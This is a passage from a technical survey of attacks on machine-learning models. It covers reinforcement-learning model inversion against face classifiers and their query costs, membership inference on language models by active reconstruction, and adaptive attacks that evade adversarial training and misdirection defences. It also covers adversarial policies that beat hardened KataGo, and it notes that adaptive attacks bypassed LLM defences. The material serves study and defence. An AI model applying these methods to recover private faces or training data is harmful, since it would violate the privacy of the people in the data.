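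In these experiments, the attacker's public photographs came from the same collection as the private ones. A real attacker would seldom be so lucky. Han and colleagues therefore trained another generator on 30,000 images from FFHQ, a set of face photographs from the website Flickr, and attacked Face.evoLVe models trained on three different collections:

| Private photographs | Public photographs from the same collection | Public photographs from FFHQ |
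|---|---|---|
| CelebA (1,000 people) | 79.3% | 43.3% |
| FaceScrub (200 people) | 47.5% | 38.5% |
| PubFig83 (50 people) | 42.0% | 40.0% |

The drop on CelebA is 36 points, while the drop on PubFig83 amounts to one person out of 50. Other attacks also did worse on CelebA. BREP-MI, which sees only labels, fell to 41.0%, slightly below the reinforcement learning attack, so seeing the scores gave the attacker little advantage under these conditions. Han and colleagues suggest that differences in cropping, lighting, background, age and gender may explain the decline.

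More training did not always help. Attack accuracy stopped improving after about 25,000 episodes on PubFig83 and about 36,000 on FaceScrub, and then fell. Han and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting, in which the agent increasingly found images that scored well on the target model but not on the separate classifier. A real attacker wouldn't have that classifier and so would have trouble knowing when to stop training.

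### The cost in queries

The agent trained for 40,000 episodes of one step each. Because α = 0, the state and the guidance vector produce the same image, so each episode requires one new query to the target model, or about 40,000 distinct images per person. The algorithm trains a new agent for each person, so reconstructing all 1,000 people would take about 40 million queries.

Published counts are higher. Li and colleagues report 80,000 queries per person, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction Exposes Your Face*, report nearly 120,000. This is probably because the formula uses the target model's scores three times, for two images, s′ and a. An attacker can avoid the extra queries by storing each answer and reusing it.

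Li and colleagues note that commercial face recognition services charge at least $0.001 per query. At that price, 40,000 queries cost $40 and 120,000 cost $120, which is affordable for an attacker targeting one person. Targeting 1,000 people would cost at least $40,000. Detection may be a bigger obstacle than cost, because a provider could notice an attacker submitting tens of thousands of similar faces.

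A later attack by Liu and colleagues needs far fewer queries. It trains a single network to translate a list of scores into a latent vector, then uses that network for every target. It took about 130,000 queries for 300 people, or roughly 430 each, and reached 86.5% against ResNet-152. Liu and colleagues also list LOKT, the label-only attack that trains substitute models, at 92.1%. LOKT used no scores but took about 42,000 queries per person, close to the minimum for the reinforcement-driven attack.

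### Low resolution and stronger white-box attacks

On 64 by 64 pixel images, Han and colleagues beat early white-box attacks. On the same ResNet-152 test, Liu and colleagues report 92.9% for LOMMA and 100% for PLG-MI, two newer white-box attacks. The 2023 comparison by Han and colleagues therefore didn't establish that hiding the parameters makes no difference.

The gap can be much wider at higher resolution. Li and colleagues ran the reinforcement-driven attack and the white-box Plug-and-Play attack against publicly available face classifiers that take larger images and recognise thousands of people. On a ResNet-50 trained on VGGFace2, a collection of face photographs, Plug-and-Play reached 100% and the reinforcement-driven attack 43%. On SphereFace, a network trained on more than 10,000 people, the figures were 57% and 0%. Both tests used a generator trained on CelebA. With one trained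 on FFHQ, the reinforcement-driven attack improved to 63% on the ResNet-50 and 16% on SphereFace. These results support the earlier expectation that recent high-resolution white-box attacks would outperform the reinforcement-driven attack in a direct comparison.

Even the better scores somewhat overstate the attack's success. Li and colleagues found that the reinforcement-driven attack produced some badly distorted images that the evaluation classifier still accepted with high confidence. This was most obvious on the older VGGFace classifiers, where the attack's accuracy reached 71%. They reduced the problem in their own attack by keeping the latent vectors within a normal range, a constraint the 2023 reward lacks. Their attack trains substitute models, then improves the result with an ordinary gradient-free search. It roughly matched the reinforcement-driven attack on the VGGFace2 ResNet-50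 with the CelebA generator, using 3,500 queries for one person.

### A version with two agents and a version with PPO

Two later papers kept the basic approach and changed the search. In *Distributional Black-Box Model Inversion Attack with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Bao, Wei and colleagues (2024) search for a distribution of suitable latent vectors instead of a single vector, with a mean μ and a spread σ for each number in the vector. The attacker can then draw many vectors from the distribution and get images of the same person with different expressions, hair or lighting.

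One agent adjusts the means and another adjusts the spreads. Each is rewarded for its own contribution as well as the joint result. For example, part of the mean agent's reward comes from a face generated with the new means and the old spreads. The learning algorithm, MADDPG, trains each agent with a critic that also takes the other agent's actions as input. Bao and colleagues also increase α during training, so the agents make large changes early and smaller ones later.

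They used a stricter test of success, which required both the target model and a separate classifier to recognise the intended person. On CelebA, their attack reached 89.8% against ResNet-152, compared with 81.2% for the attack of Han and colleagues, and 85.8% against VGG16, compared with 64.2%. It did worse than Han and colleagues' attack on FaceScrub, reaching 37.5% compared with 42.0%. Its FaceScrub result rose to 49.0% when the generator was trained on FFHQ, although less similar public data should make the task harder.

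The quality of the distributions also varied from person to person. Bao and colleagues drew 500 samples for each of 200 people, and for about a third of them, half or more of the samples failed. The algorithm uses at least four different images per round, so its 40,000 rounds imply around 160,000 queries per person. The gain in accuracy therefore probably requires more queries.

*PPO-MI* was an attempt to make the attack less demanding. It uses proximal policy optimisation, which makes training more stable by limiting how much the policy can change in one update. The mixing formula and the weights of 2, 2 and 8 are the same as in the 2023 attack, but the reward depends on predicted labels instead of scores. The agent earns 2 if the current state produces a face with the intended person's label and another 2 if the action does. It also receives an exploration bonus β, weighted by 8, when the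 two faces get different labels.

Taken literally, this reward gives the agent 4 if both faces are right and 2 + 8β if only one is. When β exceeds 0.25, the agent earns more for getting one face right than for getting both right, so the bonus must be small.

*PPO-MI* reports an accuracy of 79.7% on CelebA, compared with 76.3% for the attack of Han and colleagues, and gains of about three points on PubFig83 and five on FaceScrub. Its claim to greater efficiency is harder to assess, because one table lists 20,000 queries while the text elsewhere gives 40,000 episodes, the same as the earlier attack. The CelebA result for KED-MI is also inconsistent, at 72.4% in a table and 82.4% in the discussion, and *PPO-MI* beats only the lower figure. The small improvement in accuracy is plausible, but a clearer experiment is needed to show that the attack halves the number of queries.

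### Training a language model to reconstruct candidate texts

In all these attacks, the target model stays fixed while a separate agent learns to search. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (Yin, Morris and colleagues, 2026) instead turns a copy of the target model into the agent to perform membership inference on a list of candidate texts.

Earlier methods measure the probability a model assigns to a text, or how closely its continuations resemble the original, without changing the model's parameters. Yin and colleagues suspected that the parameters hold traces of training data that these measurements miss. Other research had suggested that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a model can already do and adds little new information. If so, a model should learn to reconstruct a text it was trained on more easily than one it wasn't.

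The attacker splits each candidate into an opening and an ending. The model receives the opening, typically about half the text, and writes up to 32 continuations. Each gets a reward between 0 and 1 for its similarity to the true ending, based on shared words, shared phrases and words in the same order. Continuations that are much too long or too short lose part of the reward. The training algorithm then makes the higher-reward continuations more likely. After 30 to 200 rounds, depending on the dataset, the attacker generates new continuations and uses their similarity to the true ending as the membership score.

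A reward based only on the true ending would create a problem. With enough training, the model could learn to reproduce any candidate, whether or not it had seen the text before. Yin and colleagues therefore add seven distractors, which are endings taken from other candidates. If g₀ is the true ending and g₁ to g₇ are the distractors, the reward for a continuation ŷ is

r(ŷ) = max{sim(ŷ, g₀), sim(ŷ, g₁), …, sim(ŷ, g₇)}.

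Suppose a continuation has a similarity of 0.30 to the true ending and at most 0.12 to any distractor. It earns 0.30, and training pushes the model towards the true ending. If its similarity is instead 0.10 to the true ending and 0.15 to the closest distractor, it earns 0.15, and training pushes the model towards the wrong text. The reward doesn't indicate which of the eight endings is correct, so a model that remembers the text has an advantage.

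A refined version, ADRA+, first uses an ordinary probability-based test to estimate how likely the text is to be training data, as a number p between 0 and 1. The reward is p times the best match among all eight endings plus (1 − p) times the best match among the distractors. For the continuation that earned 0.30, the reward becomes 0.26 if p = 0.8 and 0.16 if p = 0.2. The true ending therefore has more influence when the text already looks like training data.

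Yin and colleagues measure detection by how often a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen text from outside the training data. Guessing gives 50%. The table compares the new method with the best result from methods that leave the parameters unchanged. The new method's figures are for ADRA+ except in the last row, where only the basic version applies.

| Candidate texts | Model tested | Active reconstruction | Best earlier method |
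|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | Qwen2-7B | 60.6% | 54.3% |
| Passages from books | Llama 2 7B | 78.4% | 73.6% |
| Scientific papers | Olmo 3 7B | 92.4% | 81.5% |
| AIME mathematics problems | Tulu 2 7B | 85.9% | 78.3% |
| WildChat conversations | Tulu 3 8B | 65.6% | 66.2% |
| Reasoning texts written by DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 98.4% | 90.4% |

The paper's discussion gives 97.0% for the last result, but either figure is close to perfect. The conditions for that result were favourable, since Yin and colleagues had just trained the model on those reasoning texts and nothing else. They had also added the AIME problems to Tulu 2's training themselves. On WildChat, active reconstruction did no better than an earlier method that compares the target with a second, related model, though it doesn't need the second model.

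The 92.4% for scientific papers probably overstates how well the method detects membership. The training papers date from April 2023 or earlier, while the others appeared after 2025, so a model might do worse on the newer ones because their subjects are unfamiliar. The score was only 60.6% on the Wikipedia test, which was designed to reduce such differences.

To check that reinforcement learning was responsible for the gains, Yin and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning on the AIME candidates, in which the model learns directly from the correct text. Detection got worse as this training went on, whereas it improved with reinforcement learning. Direct training probably teaches the model the unfamiliar texts too, which removes the difference between them and the familiar ones.

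The amount of text the method recovers varies widely. For the books, the average continuation contained 2.4% of the phrases of three or more tokens in the true ending, up from 1.5% before the extra training. For the DeepSeek-R1 texts, the figure rose from 22% to 48%. A small improvement in reconstruction can therefore help with detection without producing a readable copy.

The attacker needs access to the model's parameters because the method retrains the model. A service that returns only text or scores doesn't allow this. Yin and colleagues used openly available models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and a computer with eight high-end graphics processors. The attacker also needs a list of candidate texts, including their endings, because the reward compares the model's output with them. A publisher could use the method to check whether a developer had trained an open model on its books,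 but someone looking for a private letter would already need to have the letter.

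## Why adversarial training does not stop an attack that learns from responses

The reinforcement-driven attacks on face classifiers rely on a target model that keeps giving the same answer to the same input while the agent learns. Adversarial training doesn't change that, because the released model still stays fixed between queries. The evidence on how much this matters comes from evasion of image classifiers and from the board game Go, so it applies to model inversion only indirectly.

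### What adversarial training fixes in advance

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, express adversarial training as a single formula with two opposing parts:

min_θ E_(x,y)∼D [ max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here x is an image, y is its correct label and θ represents the model's parameters. The loss L is high when the model does badly on the image. The inner max finds the alteration δ, from a set S of permitted alterations, that raises the loss most. The outer min adjusts the parameters to make the average loss over the data D as low as possible under these worst alterations.

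For images, S usually allows every number in the image to change by up to a small limit. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour photographs, have 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. A common limit is 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, a change that is hard to see. Mądry and colleagues look for the worst alteration with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts every number slightly in the direction that raises the loss and pulls back any number that has passed the limit.

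If the loss is low for every alteration in S, then none of them can fool the model. Nobody can check every alteration, so in practice this guarantee depends on how good the search for high-loss alterations is. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around individual images and kept finding similar losses, which suggests that it rarely misses an alteration with a much higher loss. The training was only partly successful. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their model for handwritten digits classified 89% of images correctly, but for their CIFAR-10 model the figure was only 46%.

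The developer has to choose S, which sets the kind and size of alteration, before training. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, note that training on one kind gives only limited protection against others. An attack that changes a few pixels a lot, as the printed eyeglass frames described earlier do, is outside the usual limit. The formula also scores each image separately, with no term for a series of queries, so the model does not learn to recognise 5,000 nearly identical images as an attack. The parameters θ stop changing when training ends, so the model does not adapt during an attack.

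Model inversion doesn't fit the adversarial training formula, which covers small alterations of a photograph x with a known label y. Han and colleagues' agent instead submits new faces from a generator.

### Attacks designed for one defence and attacks that adjust themselves

A defence can look strong simply because nobody has tested it with a suitable attack. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference in 2018 and found that seven worked by depriving the attacker of a usable gradient. Some cleaned each image with a step that has no gradient before classifying it. But cleaning barely changes the image, so an attacker can run the step normally and compute the gradient as if the step weren't there. With this and similar techniques, Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. The remaining two defences were forms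 of adversarial training, and the version from Mądry and colleagues kept an accuracy of 47% on CIFAR-10 under attack, in line with their claim.

By 2020, researchers who proposed a defence nearly always tested it against attacks designed for it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still got around all thirteen defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. The researchers who proposed these defences had often reused an attack that had worked on an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Several had also combined their defence with adversarial training, and many of these combinations were weaker than adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate attacks tailored to a defence, because each defence needs its own analysis.

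In *The Adaptive Arms Race*, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) call this kind of attack "adapted" because a person has designed it with knowledge of the defence. A self-adapting attack adjusts its own settings as it runs, based on the responses it receives. They compare an attack to a device with knobs. Somebody has to invent each knob, such as the option of rotating an image before submitting it, but a reinforcement learning agent can then learn when to turn it and how far. Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion therefore still applies to inventing the knobs, but a program can do the tuning.

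### Mapping a model that always answers truthfully

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues study evasion attacks in which the attacker sees only the label the model assigns. Suppose the attacker has a photograph of a dog and wants the model to label it "cat". The attack starts from a real photograph of a cat and gradually changes it into the dog, while checking that the label stays "cat". If the attack succeeds, the final image looks like the dog to a person, but the model still labels it "cat".

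One such attack, HopSkipJump, repeats three steps. First, it finds the boundary where the label changes. It mixes the two photographs in equal parts, submits the result, and uses the label to decide which half of the range to search next. Ten queries narrow the position to about a thousandth of the original range.

Next, the attack makes many tiny random changes u₁ to u_B to the image at the boundary and submits each version. It records φ_b = +1 if the label is "cat" and φ_b = −1 if it isn't. The average

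g = (1/B) Σ φ_b u_b

points roughly towards the images that the model labels "cat". In this way the attacker gets an approximate gradient from labels alone. In the third step, the attack moves the image in that direction, then looks for the boundary again at a point closer to the dog.

HopSkipJump works because the model returns its true labels and its decision boundary stays fixed. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues use this to argue against relying on a frozen model. If the model always returns its most likely label, the attack converges on an image that no small change can improve. To prevent this, the system must sometimes return something else. It can't decide when to do so from the current image alone, because an ordinary user might submit the same image for innocent reasons, so the decision has to depend on earlier queries.

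The argument assumes that the attacker has enough queries. It also assumes that an attack that converges has found a small alteration, which doesn't follow. Convergence means only that no small change brings the image closer to the dog photograph while keeping the label "cat", and the image may still be too different to pass for the dog. If adversarial training has moved the boundary far from the photograph, an attacker could map the boundary perfectly and still find no inconspicuous alteration. Only experiments can therefore show how well a frozen model resists the attack.

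### How much adversarial training slows the attacker

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation to train agents that control two attacks, HopSkipJump and Guessing Smart. Guessing Smart takes random steps along the boundary and treats every image it submits as a possible final result. Each agent receives a summary of the attack's progress, such as the number of queries used and the rate of improvement, and adjusts three or four settings, such as the size of the next step. After training, the agents attacked 100 new pairs of CIFAR-10 images with up to 5,000 queries per pair.

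The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values, which are scaled from 0 to 1. The average starting distance was 20, and an attack succeeded if it reduced the distance to below 3. Spread evenly over the image, a distance of 3 changes each pixel value by about 14 on a scale from 0 to 255. The table gives average distances after 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 queries, with adversarial training as the only defence.

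| Attack | Model | Distance at 1,000 / 2,000 / 5,000 queries | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing Smart, default settings | Ordinary | 8.27 / 7.86 / 7.26 | 5% |
| Guessing Smart, default settings | Adversarially trained | 8.72 / 8.42 / 7.94 | 4% |
| Guessing Smart, self-adapting | Ordinary | 1.26 / 0.71 / 0.49 | 100% |
| Guessing Smart, self-adapting | Adversarially trained | 1.74 / 1.13 / 0.79 | 100% |
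| HopSkipJump, default settings | Ordinary | 3.42 / 1.43 / 0.41 | 100% |
| HopSkipJump, default settings | Adversarially trained | 3.73 / 1.74 / 0.75 | 100% |
| HopSkipJump, self-adapting | Ordinary | 3.14 / 1.31 / 0.39 | 100% |
| HopSkipJump, self-adapting | Adversarially trained | 3.64 / 1.77 / 0.73 | 100% |

A developer who tested the adversarially trained model only with the default version of Guessing Smart would have thought the model very secure. With better settings, the attack's success rate rose from 4% to 100%. HopSkipJump gained almost nothing from tuning because its default settings were already good.

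Except on handwritten digits, adversarial training didn't lower the success rate of either self-adapting attack, but it did make the attackers' results worse. After 5,000 queries, for example, the default HopSkipJump needed an alteration nearly twice as large. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues explain that the attacker must either submit more queries or accept a more visible change. The effect was larger on handwritten digits, where adversarial training cut the success rate of self-adapting HopSkipJump from 74% to 34% and of self-adapting Guessing Smart from 78% to 51%.

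The 100% success rates on CIFAR-10 also make adversarial training look weaker than it is. Adversarial training commonly limits the change in each colour value to 8 steps out of 255, which keeps the altered image within a Euclidean distance of about 1.74 from the original. A threshold of 3 therefore counts attacks as successful even when their changes are larger than any covered by that training.

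*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* keeps its attack within that limit, which makes it a fairer test. As in the main experiments of Han and colleagues, each episode lasts one step. The agent proposes an alteration, and its reward is the logarithm of the highest score for a wrong label minus the logarithm of the score for the correct label. If those scores are 0.05 and 0.90, the reward is about −2.9. Once the reward rises above zero, the model gives a wrong label and the attack stops.

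Against an ordinary CIFAR-10 model, this attack succeeded on all 9,498 images, with a median of 50 queries. Against one of the best adversarially trained models, it succeeded on only 18 of 100 images, with up to 10,000 queries allowed for each. Projected gradient descent, which had access to the model's parameters, also reached 18%. The two target models differ in size and design, so adversarial training may not account for the whole difference. Still, these results are good evidence that the training works against the alterations it covers, even when the attacker learns from the responses.

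### Misleading the attacker on purpose

An active defence changes how the system responds during a suspected attack. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues built one that misdirects the attacker by returning the second most likely label when a query looks suspicious. If the model classifies an image as a cat, the attacker might get the answer "fox" and wrongly conclude that the image has crossed the decision boundary.

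Returning false labels interferes directly with HopSkipJump's gradient estimate. If the system does this for every tiny change, all the values φ_b are −1, and g becomes an average of random directions. This average shrinks towards zero as the number of queries grows, so the attack has no useful direction to follow. Refusing the queries would also block the estimate, but the attacker would then know that the system had detected something, whereas a false label looks like any other label.

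To decide which queries are suspicious, the defence uses a network that turns each image into a list of numbers. Similar images get similar lists, even if one is rotated or noisy. A query counts as suspicious if its list lies within a certain radius of the list for the latest suspicious query. The simple version uses a fixed radius. In the learning version, a second reinforcement learning agent chooses the radius for each query and is rewarded for catching the attacker and penalised for misleading ordinary users.

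A fixed defence has its own weakness, because an attacker can learn how to avoid it. Let α_t be 1 if the defence flags query t and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker can train an agent on the reward

r = Σ (1 − α_t),

which counts the queries that the defence didn't flag. Settings that lead to fewer flags then become more likely, and the attacker never needs to see how the defence works.

The proof assumes that the defence's rule doesn't change, that the attacker knows which queries the defence flagged, and that training finds the best policy. Misdirection is meant to make the second assumption false. The reward in the proof is also too simple for a real attack, because an agent could earn the maximum by submitting unrelated photographs and learn nothing useful about the boundary. In the experiments, the agent is therefore rewarded mainly for bringing the image closer to the original.

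### When both sides learn

The defender can use the same method to train against a fixed attack. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues describe the result as a turn-based game in which both players have incomplete information. The attacker sees only labels, while the defender sees the submitted images but doesn't know who sent them. In the experiments, each query was equally likely to come from the attacker or an ordinary user. While one player's policy stays fixed, the other can look for the best response to it by solving an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

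The next table shows the results on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, again with distances after 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 queries.

| Attack and active defence | Guessing Smart: distance | Success | HopSkipJump: distance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default attack, fixed radius | 15.42 / 15.35 / 15.20 | 0% | 11.10 / 10.73 / 10.38 | 4% |
| Self-adapting attack, fixed radius | 2.82 / 2.26 / 2.06 | 81% | 5.66 / 3.36 / 1.94 | 86% |
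| Default attack, learning defence | 20.01 / 20.01 / 20.00 | 0% | 17.06 / 16.40 / 15.81 | 0% |
| Self-adapting attack, trained defence that no longer learns | 8.48 / 7.68 / 6.82 | 9% | 13.59 / 12.65 / 11.39 | 1% |
| Both learning, best case for the attacker | 10.43 / 10.24 / 10.17 | 1% | 10.21 / 9.22 / 7.82 | 12% |
| Both learning, best case for the defender | 19.86 / 19.86 / 19.86 | 0% | 15.71 / 15.35 / 14.30 | 1% |

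Misdirection with a fixed radius almost completely stopped the default attacks, but self-adapting versions got around it in more than four out of five cases. Training the defence worked much better. The attacking agents did so badly against it that Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also let them rotate, crop or brighten the images before submitting them. This helped only a little, partly because changing the image also makes the boundary harder to locate.

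Adversarial training and the trained defence work better together than either does alone. Adding adversarial training to the trained defence cut the success rate of self-adapting Guessing Smart from 30% to 9%. When both sides learned, it cut HopSkipJump's best result from 23% to 12%.

The last two rows of the table come from the same set-up and differ only in which training result Tsingenopoulos and colleagues selected. When both players learn at once, there is no theoretical guarantee that they settle on stable policies, and the gap between the rows shows how much the outcome can vary.

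The trained defence is also weak against some attacks it wasn't trained on. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues tested it against OARS, a method from other researchers that adjusts existing attacks according to the system's responses. The OARS version of HopSkipJump succeeded in 65% of cases against the adversarially trained model. Training the defence against OARS reduced this to 7%. The OARS version of Guessing Smart failed every time, even before the retraining. A developer who uses such a defence would probably have to keep training it as new attacks appear.

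Misdirection gives ordinary users some wrong answers. When nobody was attacking, the trained defences reduced the adversarially trained model's accuracy from 87.8% to between 86.7% and 87.1%. The loss is small on CIFAR-10, but it would be hard to justify a system that deliberately returns the second most likely person when face recognition decides who may enter a building.

### Beating hardened Go programs

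KataGo, an openly available program for the board game Go, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to train opponents against copies of KataGo whose parameters stayed fixed. The opponents could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its parameters. During training, they used the network to predict KataGo's replies and learned only from their own moves.

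An early opponent tricked KataGo into passing too soon, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. The opponent won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead, and training it took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule about when KataGo may pass, and the opponent lost all 1,000 test games.

They then trained a new opponent against the patched KataGo, and it learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. KataGo usually predicted a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The opponent won 97% of games against KataGo with 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans. With ten million steps, which can take over an hour per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Human amateurs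 can easily beat this opponent because it learned to exploit KataGo rather than to play Go well.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began training it on positions with such rings. The existing opponent soon lost almost every game, but after further training it won 47% of games against a hardened version of KataGo.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, repeated the test on later versions of KataGo and also hardened the program more thoroughly themselves, over nine rounds of training. In each round, KataGo learned to beat the current opponent, and the opponent then trained against the improved KataGo. The table gives the computation used to train each opponent in GPU-days (one V100 graphics processor running for a day), including the training of any earlier opponent it started from.

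| Version of KataGo | Search steps per move | Cost of training the opponent | Share of KataGo's training cost | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, not hardened | 4,096 | 2,223 GPU-days | 10% | 97% |
| May 2023, hardened | 4,096 | 3,378 GPU-days | 13% | 47% |
| December 2023, hardened | 4,096 | 4,476 GPU-days | 13% | 65% |
| May 2024, hardened | 4,096 | 3,671 GPU-days | 9% | 75% |
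| Nine rounds, final opponent | 4,096 | 7,337 GPU-days | 26% | 59% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained opponent | 512 | 1,401 GPU-days | 5% | 81% |

Wang and colleagues originally estimated that training the first opponent took 14% as much compute as training KataGo. The lower figure comes from a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute.

An attacker can often adapt an existing opponent with little extra computation. The opponent that beat the May 2024 version was developed from the one from May 2023 and needed only 293 additional GPU-days. Defending against a known opponent also takes relatively little computation. In the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

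Hardening did make the attacks harder. The separately trained opponent won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 search steps, but only 4% when it used 4,096. But the hardened program had also become weaker at ordinary Go. With 4,096 steps each, the unhardened 2022 version beat the hardened nine-round version in 66% of games.

Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring. The ring's size, its position and the stones inside it changed, but Tseng and colleagues found that a human could deal with all of them in much the same way. KataGo learned to handle the rings it met in training without learning a general defence against them. It also had other weaknesses. One new opponent used no ring and beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 search steps by getting KataGo to give away two stones for no reason.

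An attack learned on one copy can also work on a system the attacker has never trained against. A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team studied the attacking program's games and then used the ring strategy without help from a computer. The expert won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program that someone else was running online.

In both Go and image classification, an attacker can keep training against a frozen system after its developer has finished hardening it, often at a fraction of the developer's cost. The attacks differ in that a Go opponent makes legal moves instead of small alterations to an image, and it isn't trying to recover private data. Language models have the same problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences, with success rates above 90% against most.

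Adversarial training is still worth using against evasion because it makes attacks harder and blocks many of the alterations it covers. It gives no guarantee against anything else, including model inversion.

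## Why robustness to altered inputs can expose training data

Adversarial training can make model inversion easier. Mejia, Gamble and colleagues found early evidence of this in *Robust or Private?* (2019), using three classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as birds, cats and trucks. Two were trained normally. The third had the same design as one of these but was adversarially trained against changes of up to 10 steps out of 255 in each colour value.

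Their simplest attack was a pixel search much like the one from 2015. It started from a plain grey image and aimed for one class, such as "bird". The ordinary network classified the image as a bird after 3 steps, but its reconstructions were full of fractal and checkerboard patterns. The search took 1,136 steps to get the same label from the adversarially trained network, which had the same design, and it produced a recognisable bird.

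Mejia and colleagues then gave the recognisable bird to the ordinary network. Its raw output for "bird" was 21, compared with an average of 11 for training photographs and 150 for the ordinary network's own reconstruction. So the ordinary network also responds strongly to the shape of a bird. A pixel search does not find that shape because many meaningless patterns score higher, and adversarial training removes most of those patterns.

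The reconstructions mainly showed features shared by the photographs in a class. Planes appeared against blue sky and boats on water, but dogs, whose backgrounds vary, appeared against plain contrasting colours. Logos on planes appeared only as blurred lines.

An image of a typical bird doesn't reveal anyone's private information. The study was also small, with one adversarially trained network and results judged largely by eye. It came before the attack by Zhang and colleagues, which uses a generator to keep the search away from meaningless patterns. With a good generator, attackers can extract likenesses from ordinary networks too, so it is unclear whether adversarial training still helps attackers.

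### Robust and non-robust features in a face

A feature is any pattern that helps a classifier tell one class from another. A robust feature still points to the right class after small changes to the image. A non-robust feature works on unaltered images, but a small change can make it point to the wrong class.

Suppose person 412 has heavy eyebrows and a broad nose. Changing each colour value by a few steps out of 255 cannot remove these features, so they are robust. The photographs of person 412 might also share a faint variation in brightness that people cannot see and that rarely occurs in photographs of anyone else. This pattern is just as useful for recognising person 412 in an unaltered photograph, but an attacker can easily erase it or add it to a photograph of person 88.

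Such a faint pattern can matter a great deal because it covers the whole image. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, here scaled from 0 to 1. Imagine a simple model that multiplies each number by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results to get the raw output for person 412. An attacker shifts every number by 0.0025, less than one step out of 255, in the direction that raises the output. The total then rises by

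150,528 × 0.01 × 0.0025 ≈ 3.8,

which multiplies the odds in favour of person 412 by about 43.

Adversarial training makes the model rely less on faint patterns like this one, because a model that relies on them does badly on the altered photographs. The model does well on those photographs if it relies on the eyebrows and nose instead, so the training favours the features that someone would need to draw a likeness.

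### Which part of the gradient the generator can follow

The choice of features also affects the gradient that a white-box attacker follows. In an attack with a generator G, the image is x = G(z), and the attacker can change only the latent vector z. By the chain rule,

∇_z L = Jᵀ ∇_x L,

where L is the attacker's loss and J describes how each pixel responds to each number in z. The gradient ∇_x L has two parts. One consists of changes that the generator can make by adjusting z, such as widening the nose. The other is perpendicular to all such changes, and multiplying by Jᵀ reduces it to zero. A faint pattern spread over the whole image belongs mostly to the second part, because a generator trained on realistic faces has little or no way to produce it. Features like the nose and eyebrows contribute more to the first part.

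Smith and colleagues measured the usable part with an alignment score that Peng and colleagues had proposed in 2025:

cos φ = ‖P ∇_x L‖ / ‖∇_x L‖.

Here P keeps only the changes that the generator can make. The score is 1 if the generator can follow the whole gradient and 0 if it can follow none. For ResNet-152 networks trained on FaceScrub, the average score was 0.14 without a defence, and 0.42 and 0.39 for two adversarially trained versions. When Smith and colleagues plotted the gradients of the adversarially trained networks, the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face were clearly visible.

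The alignment score nevertheless predicts attack accuracy poorly. When Smith and colleagues tested it on 32 models held out from the fit, the pseudo-R² was only 0.085, where 1 would be a perfect fit. This is partly because the score depends on the path one attack happens to take. The gradient explanation fits what researchers know about robust models, but they can't yet use it to predict how much a given model will leak.

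### Is memorisation to blame?

Many defences assume instead that a model leaks training images because its internal calculations depend too closely on them, so weakening that dependence should protect the images. Torp and colleagues tested this idea on face classifiers in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*.

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, the standard measure in this field, is higher when a layer's outputs depend more on the input images. At four points in an undefended ResNet-152, it was between 71.7 and 72.7, and the Plug-and-Play attack reached 88% accuracy. The TL-DMI defence, which trains only the later layers on the private photographs, cut attack accuracy to 19% but left the dependence almost unchanged, at 71.7 to 72.9.

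Another defence, BiDO, explicitly penalises dependence on the inputs. At its usual settings, measured dependence was slightly higher than without any defence, and attack accuracy was 78%. Torp and colleagues then changed the penalty's weight until measured dependence fell below 10 at the first three points, and attack accuracy rose to 82%. Lowering dependence therefore isn't enough to prevent the attack. Some other defences did lower it in places, so the results don't show that effective defences never do. For example, RoLSS, which removes a shortcut between layers, lowered it from 73 to 30 at the third point.

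In the second experiment, the researchers shuffled the labels, so the name on a photograph had nothing to do with the person in it. A network can learn such labels only by memorising each photograph. The trained network got 99.6% of the training labels right and 0.1% of the test labels. The attack failed, with an average FaceNet distance of 1.25 between its reconstructions and the closest training photograph, compared with 0.77 for correct labels.

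That failure makes sense because the attack searches for a face that fits everything under one label, and after shuffling, each label covers unrelated people. The experiment shows that memorisation alone doesn't make this kind of attack work, but a different attack might still recover the memorised photographs one by one.

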